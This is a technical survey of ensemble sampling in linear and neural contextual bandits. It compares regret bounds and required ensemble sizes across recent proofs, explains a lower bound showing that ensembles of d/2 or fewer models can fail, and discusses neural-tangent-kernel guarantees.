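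The bound is of little use for smaller ensembles. In the same example, its second term exceeds the largest possible regret unless the ensemble has at least about 1,900 models. The dependence on K is also a problem when the actions are continuous. Janz and colleagues note that covering the unit ball finely enough takes on the order of 2^{d−1} arms, or about half a million for d = 20.

The comparison table in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) lists the ensemble size required for this result as dT, while Qin and colleagues give KT/d. The two agree in the example above only because K equals d². With 1,000 arms, dT would still be 100,000, but KT/d would be a million.

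Qin and colleagues suspected their analysis was loose, and conjectured that the second term could depend on d instead of K. They also noted that ensembles of 30 models or fewer had outperformed other leading methods in many practical problems. In Lu and Van Roy's simulations with independent arms, the number of models needed to come close to Thompson sampling seemed to grow more slowly than K. Later proofs support Qin and colleagues' suspicion. The proof in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) needs only on the order of d log T models.

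### Whether forced exploration still works with about log T models

Before the error was discovered, Phan and colleagues used forced exploration to obtain sublinear regret from an ensemble of order log T models. Their argument quoted the 2017 regret bound, and Qin and colleagues write that the paper by Phan and colleagues inherits the error.

The conclusion still holds, however, because the argument uses only the KL bound, not that regret bound. The KL bound is valid no matter how the agent chooses its actions, even at random. With order log T models, the divergence stays below a constant ε, except with probability 1/T in each round. While it stays below ε, the proof for forced exploration applies unchanged. The KL bound fails in at most one round on average, so these failures add at most Δ to the expected regret.

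The theorem of Phan and colleagues concerns a single infinite run, but here the number of models depends on T, so each horizon has a different ensemble. This difference does not matter for independent Gaussian priors, because the number of random pulls of each arm does not depend on the ensemble. The posterior therefore concentrates at a guaranteed speed for any number of models. Neither Phan and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues spell out this version of the argument.

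The result is still weak in practice, partly because "order log T" omits a factor of K. For 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, the formula that Phan and colleagues quote requires about 4,700 models to keep the divergence below 1 with probability at least 1 − 1/T in each round.

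## How many models are enough when rewards are linear

With linear rewards, an ensemble whose size grows like d log T can match Thompson sampling's regret rate of d^{3/2}√T, up to logarithmic factors. A variant that occasionally redraws its noise needs even fewer models. These results date from 2024 to 2026, and each proof depends on showing that a constant share of the models stays optimistic in every direction and every round, even though the agent reuses old noise.

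### The exceedance frequency

The proofs widen the ensemble, as the frequentist proofs for Thompson sampling widen the posterior. For model j, let

S_t^j = √λ ζ^j + Σ_{s<t} x_s ξ_s^j

be its accumulated noise, where ζ^j is the random starting point and ξ_s^j is the noise for round s, both rescaled to be standard Gaussian. The model is then

θ̃_t^j = θ̂_t + γβ_t V_t⁻¹S_t^j.

The original algorithm uses σ, the standard deviation of the reward noise, in place of γβ_t, where β_t is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid and γ is a constant that the user sets.

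For any direction u, divide the noise of model j in that direction by its natural scale:

z_t^j(u) = uᵀS_t^j / √(uᵀV_t u).

If the actions did not depend on the noise, z_t^j(u) would be exactly standard normal. The exceedance frequency E_t(u, c) is the share of the m models for which z_t^j(u) is at least c.

Let x* be the best action and set u = V_t⁻¹x*. Model j's estimate for x* is the ridge estimate plus γβ_t w_t(x*) z_t^j(u), where w_t(x*) is the width defined earlier. When the true parameter lies in the confidence ellipsoid, the ridge estimate for x* is too low by at most β_t w_t(x*). A model with z_t^j(u) ≥ 1/γ makes up for the largest possible underestimate, so it is optimistic. The chance of drawing an optimistic model is therefore at least E_t(u, 1/γ).

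The agent doesn't know x*, and the relevant direction u changes as data come in. For example, if V_t is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and x* = (0.6, 0.8), then u = (0.006, 0.8), which points almost entirely along the direction the agent has explored least. Because u depends on V_t, and V_t depends on past noise, the proofs bound the exceedance frequency for all directions at once.

Suppose that E_t(u, 1/γ) is at least p for every direction and every round. By the waiting-time argument for optimistic draws, regret is then at most of order

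(γ/p) · G · β_T · √(dT log T),

where G bounds the length of the normalised noise vector V_t^{−1/2}S_t^j of the chosen model. Both G and β_T are of order √(d log T), so a constant p gives d^{3/2}√T up to logarithms. If p shrinks as the ensemble grows, the bound gets worse.

A larger γ makes optimism more likely. With γ = 40, the value in the 2026 theorems, a standard normal variable exceeds 1/γ with probability 49%, compared with 16% for γ = 1. Stronger noise requires no extra computation, but γ multiplies the regret bound.

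### From one optimistic model to a constant share

Janz and colleagues gave the first frequentist bound for an ensemble of order d log T. They tracked the average of z_t^j(u)² over the models. Each new noise term pulls this average back towards a fixed positive value, and with high probability it never falls too low in any direction u. At least one model's square is no smaller than the average, so that model's z_t^j(u) must be large, either positive or negative. The agent flips the sign of the chosen model's noise with probability one half, so one of the 2m combinations of model and sign is then certain to be optimistic.

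A 1/(2m) chance of optimism is a very weak guarantee. If one model in a hundred has z = 10 and the others have z = 0, the average square is 1, but only that one model can be optimistic. With p = 1/(2m), the regret bound grows like m^{3/2}, which leads to d^{5/2}√T when m is of order d log T. Doubling the ensemble would multiply the bound by about 2.8, although nothing suggests that larger ensembles perform worse. Janz and colleagues recognised that the analysis was probably loose. They suggested bounding the median of the squares instead of the average, but did not know whether that was possible.

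They also noted that the agent can avoid this problem by taking the action with the highest predicted reward across all m models. A single optimistic model is then enough, and the same proof gives a regret bound of d^{3/2}√T. However, the agent has to find the best action under all m models in every round instead of under one, which takes a lot of computation if the action set is large or complicated.

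Lee and Oh (2024), in *Improved Regret of Linear Ensemble Sampling*, proved the d^{3/2}√T rate for the usual random choice of model, without the sign flips. Their bound does not grow with the ensemble size m, but m has to be of order K log T for K fixed arms, as in Lu and Van Roy's counting argument. This is modest for a few dozen arms, but covering the unit ball in 30 dimensions takes on the order of 2^29 arms, which makes K log T about five billion.

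Lee and Oh also connected ensembles to perturbed-history exploration, which redraws all the noise every round. If an ensemble has T models and the agent uses each in exactly one round, no model's noise influences any action before that model's turn, so using the model is equivalent to drawing fresh noise. Perturbed-history exploration is therefore a special case of ensemble sampling with m = T. Lee and Oh used this to prove that it has a d^{3/2}√T regret bound that does not depend on the number of arms.

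The table compares these results with the two from 2026. It omits constants, and logarithmic factors in the regret.

| Source | Ensemble size | Frequentist regret | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janz and colleagues | d log T | d^{5/2}√T | Any bounded action set; random sign flips |
| Lee and Oh | K log T | d^{3/2}√T | K fixed arms; Gaussian or other symmetric, light-tailed noise |
| *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* | d log T | d^{3/2}√T | Any bounded, fixed action set; Gaussian noise |
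| Hwang and Oh | d log d + d log log T | d^{3/2}√T, or d√(T log K) with K arms | Action set may change each round; Gaussian noise, redrawn occasionally |

Lee and Oh conjectured that d^{3/2}√T is the best possible rate for ensemble sampling, because Hamidi and Bayati had shown that Thompson sampling can fail without widening. The last row shows that a better rate is possible when K is much smaller than e^d, so the conjecture can hold only for large or infinite action sets.

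### Each model's noise as a Brownian motion

The proof in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* shows that at least a tenth of the models stay optimistic throughout. It starts with a single fixed direction u. The noise of model j in that direction is

uᵀS_t^j = √λ uᵀζ^j + Σ_{s<t} (uᵀx_s) ξ_s^j.

The agent chooses x_s before it draws ξ_s^j, so each term in the sum is a fresh Gaussian whose variance, (uᵀx_s)², is fixed before the draw.

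A Brownian motion is a continuous random path that starts at zero. Its change over any period of length τ is Gaussian with variance τ and independent of the earlier path. We can therefore picture the noise of model j in a direction u as a Brownian path observed at certain times. Suppose u = (1, 0) and λ = 80. The starting vector ζ^j corresponds to running the path for 80 units of time. The action (1, 0) then adds 1 unit, the action (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.36, and the action (0, 1) adds nothing because it carries no information about direction u. After these three actions, the total time is 81.36, which equals uᵀV_t u.

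All m models learn from the same actions, so we evaluate their paths at the same times. The paths themselves are independent of each other. The ensemble's influence on its own data made earlier proofs difficult, but here it affects only when we evaluate the paths.

Those times can still depend on the paths. The agent might stop exploring a direction just when few models have high values there, and the clock would then stop at that time. The proof rules this out by showing that enough paths are high at every time between λ and λ + T, so it doesn't matter which times the agent's choices select.

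### A grid in logarithmic time

That range contains infinitely many times, but the paths change little between nearby ones. Relative to its typical size √τ at time τ, a Brownian path changes about as much between times 80 and 160 as between 5,000 and 10,000, so the natural time scale is logarithmic. If we divide the path by √τ and plot it against log τ, we get a process that is standard normal at every time and whose statistical behavior stays the same throughout.

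The proof divides the range into steps over which the clock grows by 0.4%. For λ = 80 and T = 10,000, about 1,210 steps cover it. Within each step, the argument is as follows:

1. At the start, each path lies above 0.25√τ with probability 40%.
2. A path that starts that high stays above 0.05√τ for the whole step with probability at least one half.
3. On average, at least 20% of the paths therefore stay above 0.05√τ during the step.
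4. The paths are independent, so the probability that fewer than 10% do so is at most e^{−m/40}.

The probability that at least one step fails is at most 1,210 × e^{−m/40}. About 650 models are enough to keep it below 1 in 10,000. For a million rounds, the same guarantee takes about 680. For one direction, the horizon has little effect because the number of steps grows like log T, and the ensemble only has to grow with the logarithm of that number.

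### Covering every direction

The proof uses a large ensemble because the bound must hold in all directions. It places a finite net of directions on the unit sphere, dense enough that every direction is close to one in the net. It then applies the single-direction argument to each direction in the net with a threshold of 0.05, twice the 1/γ = 0.025 needed for optimism. The extra 0.025 allows for the change in z_t^j(u) between a direction and its neighbour in the net.

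How fine the net must be depends on how fast z_t^j(u) can change with u. If the agent has explored one direction thousands of times and another hardly at all, V_t stretches the space very unevenly, and two nearly identical directions can have quite different values of z. The proof bounds the rate of change by a multiple of √(1 + T/λ), so a longer horizon requires a finer net, which is the source of the log T.

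With d = 30, T = 10,000, λ = 80 and a failure probability of δ = 1/T, neighbouring directions must be within about 1/22,000 of each other, so the net has on the order of 10^144 points. The ensemble size depends on the logarithm of this number, so about 14,000 models suffice. The net accounts for roughly 95% of these models.

### Redrawing the noise when the data have grown

Hwang and Oh reduced this requirement by changing the algorithm. Their agent remembers the design matrix V_τ from the last time it drew fresh noise. It keeps adding noise to each new reward as usual, until V_t exceeds (1 + α)V_τ in at least one direction. With α = 1, this happens when the accumulated information about some direction has more than doubled. The agent then discards the old noise of every model and replaces it with

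S_t^j = V_t^{1/2} g^j,

where g^j is a new standard Gaussian vector. This has the covariance that the accumulated noise would have had if the actions had been fixed in advance. The agent keeps the design matrix and the ridge estimate, so it loses no data.

These redraws are rare. Each one requires the determinant of the design matrix to have grown by a factor of more than 1 + α since the last, and the determinant can't grow by more than (1 + T/(λd))^d in total. The number of periods between redraws is therefore at most

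1 + d log(1 + T/(λd)) / log(1 + α).

In the example with 30 dimensions and 10,000 rounds, this is 72.

Within each period, V_t stretches the space by at most a factor of 1 + α relative to its shape at the start. If directions are measured relative to that starting shape, the net no longer has to become finer as T grows. The proof uses a separate net for each period and adds up the failure probabilities. The number of periods grows with log T, but the ensemble size depends on this number only through its logarithm, so the term d log T shrinks to d log d + d log log T. The failure probability δ adds a term log(1/δ), which is log T when δ = 1/T and is not multiplied by d.

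Fresh noise also improves the regret bound when there are only K arms. A Gaussian draw typically deviates by about one standard deviation for a single arm, but the largest deviation is of order √(log K) among K arms and √d over all directions in d dimensions. Thompson sampling achieves d√(T log K) regret because each draw is new, which lets the analysis use √(log K) instead of √d. In an ordinary ensemble, the old noise has influenced V_t, so it may be unusually large for the arms that matter. Hwang and Oh limit this dependence by redrawing more often, with α as small as about √(log(KT)/d) when that is below 1. They obtain the d√(T log K) rate provided that the available arms don't depend on the agent's actions.

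The redraws also help when the horizon T is unknown. The required ensemble size depends on T, so the standard approach is to guess T and double the guess whenever the agent reaches it. An ordinary ensemble then has to restart with more models, but Hwang and Oh's agent can draw a larger ensemble from the current design matrix and keep all its data. In their simulations over 10,000 rounds, restarting substantially increased the ordinary ensemble's regret, while their agent performed about as well as it did with a known horizon.

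### The sizes for 30 dimensions and 10,000 rounds

Hwang and Oh compared the two algorithms on the unit ball, with a random true parameter and ten runs per setting. They used d log(T/δ) models for the ordinary ensemble and d log d + d log log T + log(1/δ) for the one with redraws, with δ = 1/T and a constant factor of 1. For d = 30 and T = 10,000, this gives 553 and 178 models. Regret was comparable. Total running time was about 30% lower with the smaller ensemble, at 0.180 seconds instead of 0.259. The saving rose from about 10% in 10 dimensions to about 37% in 50, where the sizes were 922 and 316.

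The theorems do not cover ensembles this small. As stated, the theorem in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* requires 2,000 × d log(T/δ) models, or about 1.1 million, mostly because the formula was simplified. The condition used in the proof gives the 14,000 calculated above, and the corresponding condition in Hwang and Oh's proof gives about 11,400. The earlier theorem of Janz and colleagues would require about 112,000 models and would guarantee only that one in 224,000 combinations of model and sign is optimistic.

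| Ensemble size for d = 30 and δ = 1/T | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, formula with constant 1 | 553 | 829 |
| With redraws, formula with constant 1 | 178 | 195 |
| Ordinary ensemble, condition used in the proof | about 14,000 | about 17,400 |
| With redraws, condition used in the proof | about 11,400 | about 11,700 |

With the constants from the proofs, redrawing shrinks the ensemble by less than a fifth at 10,000 rounds and by about a third at a million. The reduction grows with T, but at these horizons it is well below the two thirds implied by the simplified formulas.

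The bound on regret is even further from practice. With the constants in the 2026 proof, it comes to about 700 million for this problem, but regret can't exceed 20,000 because the best and worst actions on the unit ball differ by at most 2 per round. The bound would only become informative after more than ten trillion rounds. The theorems therefore show how the required number of models grows with d and T, but not how many models a particular problem needs.

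The experiment doesn't settle that number either. It changed the ensemble size and the redrawing at the same time, so an ordinary ensemble of 178 models might have done just as well without the redraws. The unit ball is also a favourable test, because Abeille and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling doesn't need widening on smooth action sets of this kind. Hwang and Oh found similar results for finite sets of arms, but they placed the arms at random on the sphere, so these problems are unlikely to contain the traps that Hamidi and Bayati constructed. The tested algorithm also checked only at widely spaced rounds whether to redraw, and it used λ = 1, while the theorem requires λ to be at least 80.

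### Where the proofs stop

The Brownian description is exact only for Gaussian noise. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* conjectures that the same result holds for other kinds of noise, such as adding or subtracting a fixed amount with equal probability, but proving it would require different tools. Lee and Oh's theorem already covers such noise, but it requires an ensemble of order K log T.

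A more important restriction is that all the paths must share a common clock. The proof does not cover models that each learn from their own selection of the data, as in some versions of the bootstrap, because each path would then run on its own clock. The clocks might stop at different times, each when its own path happened to be low. If a separate time can be chosen for each path, even independent paths can have a small share of high values, and the difference from the common-clock case grows with the length of the run.

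Linear rewards also make exact Thompson sampling easy, which removes the main reason for using an ensemble. Janz and colleagues write that ensemble sampling has no clear advantage in this setting and is useful there as a test of methods meant for harder models. To redraw the noise, the agent computes V_t^{1/2}g^j, which requires a square root of the design matrix. With that square root, it could instead draw directly from the widened posterior. If it redrew the noise in every round, it would be running Thompson sampling. For a model without such a matrix, it would have to refit every member to newly perturbed data at each redraw.

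Ensembles have little computational advantage over Thompson sampling when rewards are linear. In d dimensions, the standard recursive formula for least squares takes about d² multiplications for a calculation that all the models share, then about d more to update each model. For 178 models in 30 dimensions, that is about 900 multiplications per round for the shared part and roughly 5,300 for the updates. Thompson sampling takes on the order of 900 if the agent updates the matrix square root from one round to the next, and on the order of 27,000 if it recomputes the root from scratch. Hwang and Oh present their running times as evidence that ensembles can be an efficient alternative to Thompson sampling, but such comparisons depend heavily on the implementation.

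A related method, from *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024), is not restricted to m distinct draws. It also maintains about d log T random directions, but each round it sums them with fresh Gaussian weights instead of picking one, so the agent can draw infinitely many different parameters. As long as the directions reproduce the posterior covariance well, the chance of an optimistic draw no longer depends on how many individual models are optimistic.

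The number of models needed still depends on d in all of these methods. Ordinary ensemble sampling can have linear regret with d/2 models or fewer, so an ensemble size of order d log T is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

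## Why an ensemble smaller than the problem's dimension can fail

An ensemble of d/2 or fewer models, where d is the problem's dimension, can have linear regret because its starting vectors span only part of the space. The agent may never take an action outside that part, however long it runs. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* proves this for a ball-shaped action set. The proof depends on that shape and on details of the algorithm, so it does not carry over directly to finite action sets or neural networks.

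### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the agent can choose any vector of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and m ≤ d/2. For any distribution of starting vectors, any penalty λ and any noise scale γ, there is a parameter θ* of length 1 such that, with probability at least one half,

R(n) ≥ n/4 for every n ≥ 1.

Expected regret is therefore at least n/8, which is 1,250 after 10,000 rounds and 125,000 after a million.

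In the notation of the previous section, model j is

θ̃_t^j = V_t⁻¹[Σ_{s<t} x_s r_s + γβ_t(√λ ζ^j + Σ_{s<t} x_s ξ_s^j)].

Let U be the subspace spanned by the starting vectors ζ^1, …, ζ^m. It has at most m dimensions, and the agent never leaves it:

1. Before any data arrive, each model is a multiple of its starting vector, so it lies in U.
2. The best action in a ball is the unit vector that points the same way as the model. The first action therefore lies in U too.
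3. The bracket in the formula contains only multiples of past actions and of a starting vector, so it lies in U.
4. For any v in U, V_t v = λv + Σ x_s(x_sᵀv) is also in U. Since V_t is invertible, V_t⁻¹ maps U to itself as well.
5. The updated models therefore lie in U, and so does the next action. The same reasoning applies in every later round.

The rewards cannot correct this. If a direction w is perpendicular to U, then x_sᵀw = 0 for every past action x_s, so the rewards carry no information about the component of θ* along w.

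The best action overall earns 1 on average, while the best action in U earns the length of θ*'s projection onto U. If θ* is drawn uniformly from all directions, the projection's squared length is at most 1/2 with probability at least one half, by symmetry, because at least half the dimensions lie outside U. When this happens, the agent loses at least 1 − √(1/2) ≈ 0.29 per round. This probability is an average over θ*, so there is at least one fixed θ* for which the agent loses this much with probability at least one half.

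The averaging step also shows that regret is linear on average over all directions of θ*, so the failure does not require an unusual θ*, and Bayesian regret under a uniform prior is linear too. Stronger noise does not help, because it only moves the models within U.

### One model in two dimensions

With d = 2 and m = 1, all the agent's actions lie on one line. Suppose the starting vector is (0.6, 0.8) and θ* is the perpendicular vector (0.8, −0.6). Let λ = 1 and, for simplicity, γβ_t = 1.

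The agent first plays (0.6, 0.8), which has a mean reward of zero. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.3 and draws a noise term of −1.6. Its model becomes (1 + 0.3 − 1.6)/2 = −0.15 times the starting vector, so it next plays (−0.6, −0.8), which also has a mean reward of zero. The agent can switch between these two actions forever, and its regret grows by 1 per round.

After 10,000 rounds, the width is 0.01 along the line and still 1 in the direction of θ*, so the design matrix V_t shows that the agent has not explored that direction. Thompson sampling would use this information, and its draws would still vary widely there. The single model has no component in that direction, so the agent never tries it.

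If the starting vector is Gaussian, the line is equally likely to make any angle φ with θ*. The agent loses at least 1 − |cos φ| per round, which averages 0.36 over φ. It avoids linear regret only if the line passes exactly through θ*, which has probability zero.

### What is known above d/2

The published theorem stops at d/2, but the argument that keeps the agent in U works for any m below d. With Gaussian starting vectors, the squared length of the projection averages m/d, so the average regret per round is at least 1 − √(m/d). For d = 30 this gives:

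| Models | Average regret per round, at least | Over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 8,200 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 2,900 |
| 25 | 0.087 | 870 |
| 29 | 0.017 | 170 |

An experiment with 29 models could easily miss the failure. Ignoring constants, d√T is 3,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the linear loss exceeds d√T only after about 3.2 million rounds.

With d or more models, Gaussian starting vectors almost surely span the whole space, so the lower-bound argument no longer applies. For ordinary ensemble sampling, nobody has settled what happens at ensemble sizes between d and order d log T, where the upper bound starts to apply. Occasional redraws lower the sufficient size to roughly d log d, but the lower bound does not cover that version of the algorithm.

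The existing upper-bound proof cannot close this gap. It requires that, in every direction, a constant share of the models have positive noise. With d models or fewer and linearly independent starting vectors, there is always a direction in which every model's noise is negative. A classical result about random points in a half-space implies that, with 2d models, such a direction exists half the time. With 120 models in 30 dimensions, the probability is below one in ten million. This limits the proof method but does not show that 2d models fail, since the agent may never need that direction.

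Hwang and Oh overstate the lower bound when they write that ensembles with "only m = Θ(d)" models can have linear regret. Θ(d) includes 2d and 100d models, which the theorem does not cover. Their test on the ball, with about 6d and 18d models, did not show linear regret.

### Which assumptions the proof needs

When the action set is a ball, the best action is parallel to the model. If the set were instead an ellipse whose second axis was 0.9 times as long as the first, the best action for a model along (0.6, 0.8) would point along (0.6, 0.65), so the agent would choose an action off its line in the first round.

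The proof also requires the penalty λ to be the same in every direction. With penalties of 1 and 4 on the two coordinates, a reward for the action (0.6, 0.8) would move the estimate along (0.6, 0.2), off the line. Either change breaks the proof but doesn't guarantee low regret, because the agent might still explore the missing directions too slowly.

The tie-breaking rule matters less. When a model is exactly zero, every action looks equally good and the agent could pick one outside U, so the theorem assumes that the agent plays the zero vector. With Gaussian starting vectors, a model is almost surely never exactly zero.

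The proof also shows that the number of independent starting directions matters, not the number of models. If a thousand models all start from the same nonzero vector, U is a line and they all stay on it.

### Finite action sets

With finitely many arms, the best arm under a model in U usually lies outside U. Existing theorems rule out a general minimum ensemble size of d/2. For example, the ensemble size in Lee and Oh's theorem is of order K log T, which does not depend on d, so a problem with ten arms and a million features does not need half a million models.

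For K = d perpendicular arms, the number of models required probably does not grow with d. The proof in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* has to cover every direction because the relevant one, V_t⁻¹x*, usually changes as data come in. With perpendicular arms, V_t is diagonal and V_t⁻¹x* always points along the best arm, so it is enough to cover that single direction. This takes about 650 models for 10,000 rounds, whether d is 30 or 3,000. The result follows from the steps of the proof, but nobody has stated it as a theorem.

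*Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* reports an experiment with linear rewards, 200 arms and 100 dimensions in which an ensemble of only ten models did not collapse. After 10,000 rounds, its average regret was 434, compared with 401 for an ensemble of 10,000 models and 477 for Thompson sampling.

The test may have needed little exploration, though. In the same paper's main linear experiment, the noise added to the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the real noise, so the agent was close to greedy. In a longer run with the same numbers of arms and dimensions, an agent that explored by occasionally acting at random had only about 1.5 times the regret of ensemble sampling.

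On finite sets, a small ensemble can instead fail because all its models initially underestimate the best arm, as in the earlier example where ten models had a 35% chance of never trying it. The probability of this falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. But on the ball, the probability of failure is at least one half whenever d ≥ 2m, however large m is. A very fine grid of arms on a ball could combine both problems, since greedy actions would stay close to U at first, but no theorem covers this case.

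### Fresh noise

Thompson sampling escapes the trap with a single draw per round because each draw has a fresh random component in every direction. If an ensemble agent kept its starting vectors and redrew only the noise attached to past rewards every round, its models would stay in U, because each of those noise terms multiplies an action in U. To escape, the agent has to redraw the starting vectors as well, or add other noise that reaches every direction.

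The redraws of Hwang and Oh do this because the new noise covers all d dimensions. With λ = 1 and α = 1, if a single model's actions all lie along one line, the first redraw comes after two plays, and the next action is almost surely off the line. Hwang and Oh call order d an "intrinsic" barrier for ensemble size, but the theorem they cite does not prove this for their own algorithm, and no one has proved that their algorithm works with fewer than d/2 models.

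### Forced exploration

Random actions can also take the agent out of U, but each one adds at most one dimension. With exploration probability 1/t, the agent takes about ten random actions in 10,000 rounds. With 15 models in 30 dimensions, its actions then span at most 25 dimensions, and by the table above it still loses at least 0.087 per round on average. Reaching the other 15 dimensions requires at least 15 random actions, which would take about 1.8 million rounds.

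More regular exploration works without any ensemble. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, proved that a policy alternating between exploration and greedy phases has regret of order d√T on the unit sphere, and that no policy can improve on this rate. In one such schedule, cycle c consists of d exploratory actions, one along each axis, followed by c greedy actions. The calculation is simple:

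- The exploratory actions cost about d per cycle.
- After c cycles, the squared error of the estimate is about d/c, if the noise has variance 1.
- On a sphere, the loss from a slightly wrong direction is about half the squared error, so the c greedy actions together cost about d/2.
- T rounds contain about √(2T) cycles once T is large, so total regret is of order d√T.

In 30 dimensions, the exploratory actions lose about 3,400 over 10,000 rounds, more than the minimum loss of 2,900 for an ensemble of 15 models that never leaves U. Over a million rounds, they lose about 41,000, while the ensemble loses at least 290,000.

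The same schedule should give regret of order √T for a fixed d even if a single perturbed model chooses the "greedy" actions, because the regular exploration shrinks the model's noise in every direction. This is an inference from the calculation, not a published theorem. The argument relies on the curvature of the sphere. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis extend their result to other strongly convex action sets, but warn that separating exploration from exploitation may not work for arbitrary action sets.

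### Which dimension matters for a neural network

Regret depends only on the predictions for the available actions, so the dimension that matters can be much smaller than the number of weights in a network. A network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units, one output and no bias terms has 12,100 weights. If d were the number of weights, an ensemble of size d/2 would have 6,050 networks. With 50 fixed arms, however, the predictions are only 50 numbers, and many different changes to the weights leave all of them the same. Similarly, adding a million features that are always zero to a linear problem makes θ* longer but doesn't make the problem harder.

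*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) bounds regret using an effective dimension. It points out that a bound based on the number of weights would be vacuous, because there are usually far more weights than rounds. The effective dimension is computed from a matrix H that compares inputs by the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. If the gradients at two inputs are nearly parallel, training on one input also changes the prediction for the other, so the two inputs count as little more than one direction.

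For K fixed arms, *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* defines the effective dimension as

d̃ = log det(I + TH/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

With 50 arms, 10,000 rounds and λ = 1, d̃ is about 35 if the arms' gradients are perpendicular and of length 1, which makes H the identity matrix. If the gradients are almost identical, d̃ is close to 1, even though the network has the same number of weights in both cases.

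The designer must choose the number of networks before the run, but the effective dimension depends on the inputs the agent will meet. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) describes it as a measure of the underlying dimension of the observed contexts. If the set of arms is fixed and known, the designer can in principle compute the effective dimension in advance, and it stays bounded as T grows. If new users or situations arrive every round, H includes inputs that the designer has not seen when choosing the number of networks.

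The effective dimension can also keep growing. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that, if every eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀, then d̃ is at least

TK log(1 + λ₀/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

With ten new contexts per round, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.01, this is about 86 after 10,000 rounds and about 6,200 after a million. It grows more slowly if later contexts resemble earlier ones, because the smallest eigenvalue then shrinks as data accumulate. Even a reliable value of d̃ would not give a minimum ensemble size, because nobody has proved a version of the d/2 theorem for neural networks.

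## Guarantees for ensembles of neural networks

The existing regret bound for ensembles of neural networks covers networks so wide that training barely changes their weights, which makes them behave like linear models. The networks that researchers test are far narrower. Ensemble++ and a kernel-based analysis avoid parts of this problem, but neither gives a guarantee for the neural ensembles in use.

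### A wide network as a linear model

Let f(x; θ) be the network's prediction for action x with weights θ, and let θ_0 be the starting weights. Near θ_0,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_0),

where g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, taken at θ_0. The right-hand side is linear in θ, so g(x) acts as a fixed feature vector. Neural bandit algorithms often pair up neurons at the start so that their outputs cancel and f(x; θ_0) = 0.

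The approximation becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. Suppose the output is a sum over N neurons, divided by √N. Training can change the output by 1 while moving each weight by only about 1/√N, because the small changes add up. The approximation ignores terms that are quadratic in these changes. Each is about 1/N, so they sum to about 1, and dividing by √N leaves an error of about 1/√N. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) explains that, in the limit of infinite width, the suitably scaled inner product of the gradients at two inputs converges to a fixed function of those inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

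An arm's mean reward h(x) doesn't have to be linear in x. Let H be the matrix of kernel values between K fixed arms. If H is invertible and the network is wide enough, some θ* satisfies h(x) = g(x)ᵀ(θ* − θ_0) for every arm. Finding θ* means solving K linear equations with far more than K unknowns. *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (2022) uses the existence of θ* in its regret proof.

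The solution may lie far from θ_0, though. Its distance from θ_0 is at most S/√N, where S = √(2hᵀH⁻¹h) and h lists the K mean rewards. The regret bound grows with S. For example, take two arms whose gradients have length 1 and an inner product of 0.99. If both means are 0.5, S is about 0.7. If they are 0.5 and −0.5, S is 10, because the network has to fit different rewards to two inputs with nearly identical gradients.

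The linear proofs then still work with g(x)/√N in place of x. The bound on the sum of the squared widths becomes 2d̃ log(1 + TK/λ) + 2, where the effective dimension d̃ replaces d. Many papers use the kernel's maximal information gain instead of d̃. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes the two as the same up to logarithmic factors.

### One algorithm for two kinds of reward

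Sun, Wang and Xu extended ensemble sampling to nonlinear rewards in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. Their agent starts with a warm-up phase, choosing arms to collect data rather than to earn rewards. It then runs ensemble sampling as before, with each model minimising a penalised loss on its own noisy data.

The first version, GLM-ES, handles generalised linear rewards. The mean reward is μ(xᵀθ*) for a known increasing function μ, such as the logistic function for yes-or-no outcomes. Its regret is of order

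d^{3/2}√T + d⁴

up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the rate for linear rewards, and the second is the cost of the warm-up. Because the slope of μ varies, the proof needs a fairly precise estimate before it can guarantee a constant chance of optimism. The number of models has to be of order d log T or K log T, whichever is smaller. The d log T option reuses the common-clock argument from *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*.

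A warm-up of order d⁴ is much shorter than the order d⁹ that earlier analyses needed, but it is still long. For d = 20, d⁴ is 160,000 rounds, and the theorem's full expression, d⁴(log T)³, is about 125 million for T = 10,000. The experiments with 20 features used 500 warm-up rounds.

The second version, Neural-ES, uses a neural network for each model and pulls each arm once as its warm-up. With order K log T networks, its regret is of order

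d̃^{3/2}√T.

*Neural Thompson Sampling* and *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* have regret bounds of order d̃√T, which are lower by a factor of √d̃. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the stored noise and leave open whether a better analysis could remove it. For linear rewards and finitely many arms, Hwang and Oh avoided a similar loss by occasionally redrawing the noise, but nobody has proved that this works for neural networks.

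Both versions require T in advance. If T is unknown, restarting with guesses that each exceed the last by a factor of about 2.6 multiplies the regret bound by at most about 3.3. GLM-ES can instead keep its data and redraw all past noise at each new guess, which reduces the multiplier to 1.78. Neural-ES cannot do this, because the required width depends on T and a wider network has to train from scratch.

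### Why the number of arms still matters

The neural theorem assumes K fixed arms. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* shows that the regret bound for the upper confidence bound method can become linear in T if new contexts arrive every round. The algorithm may still do well then, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

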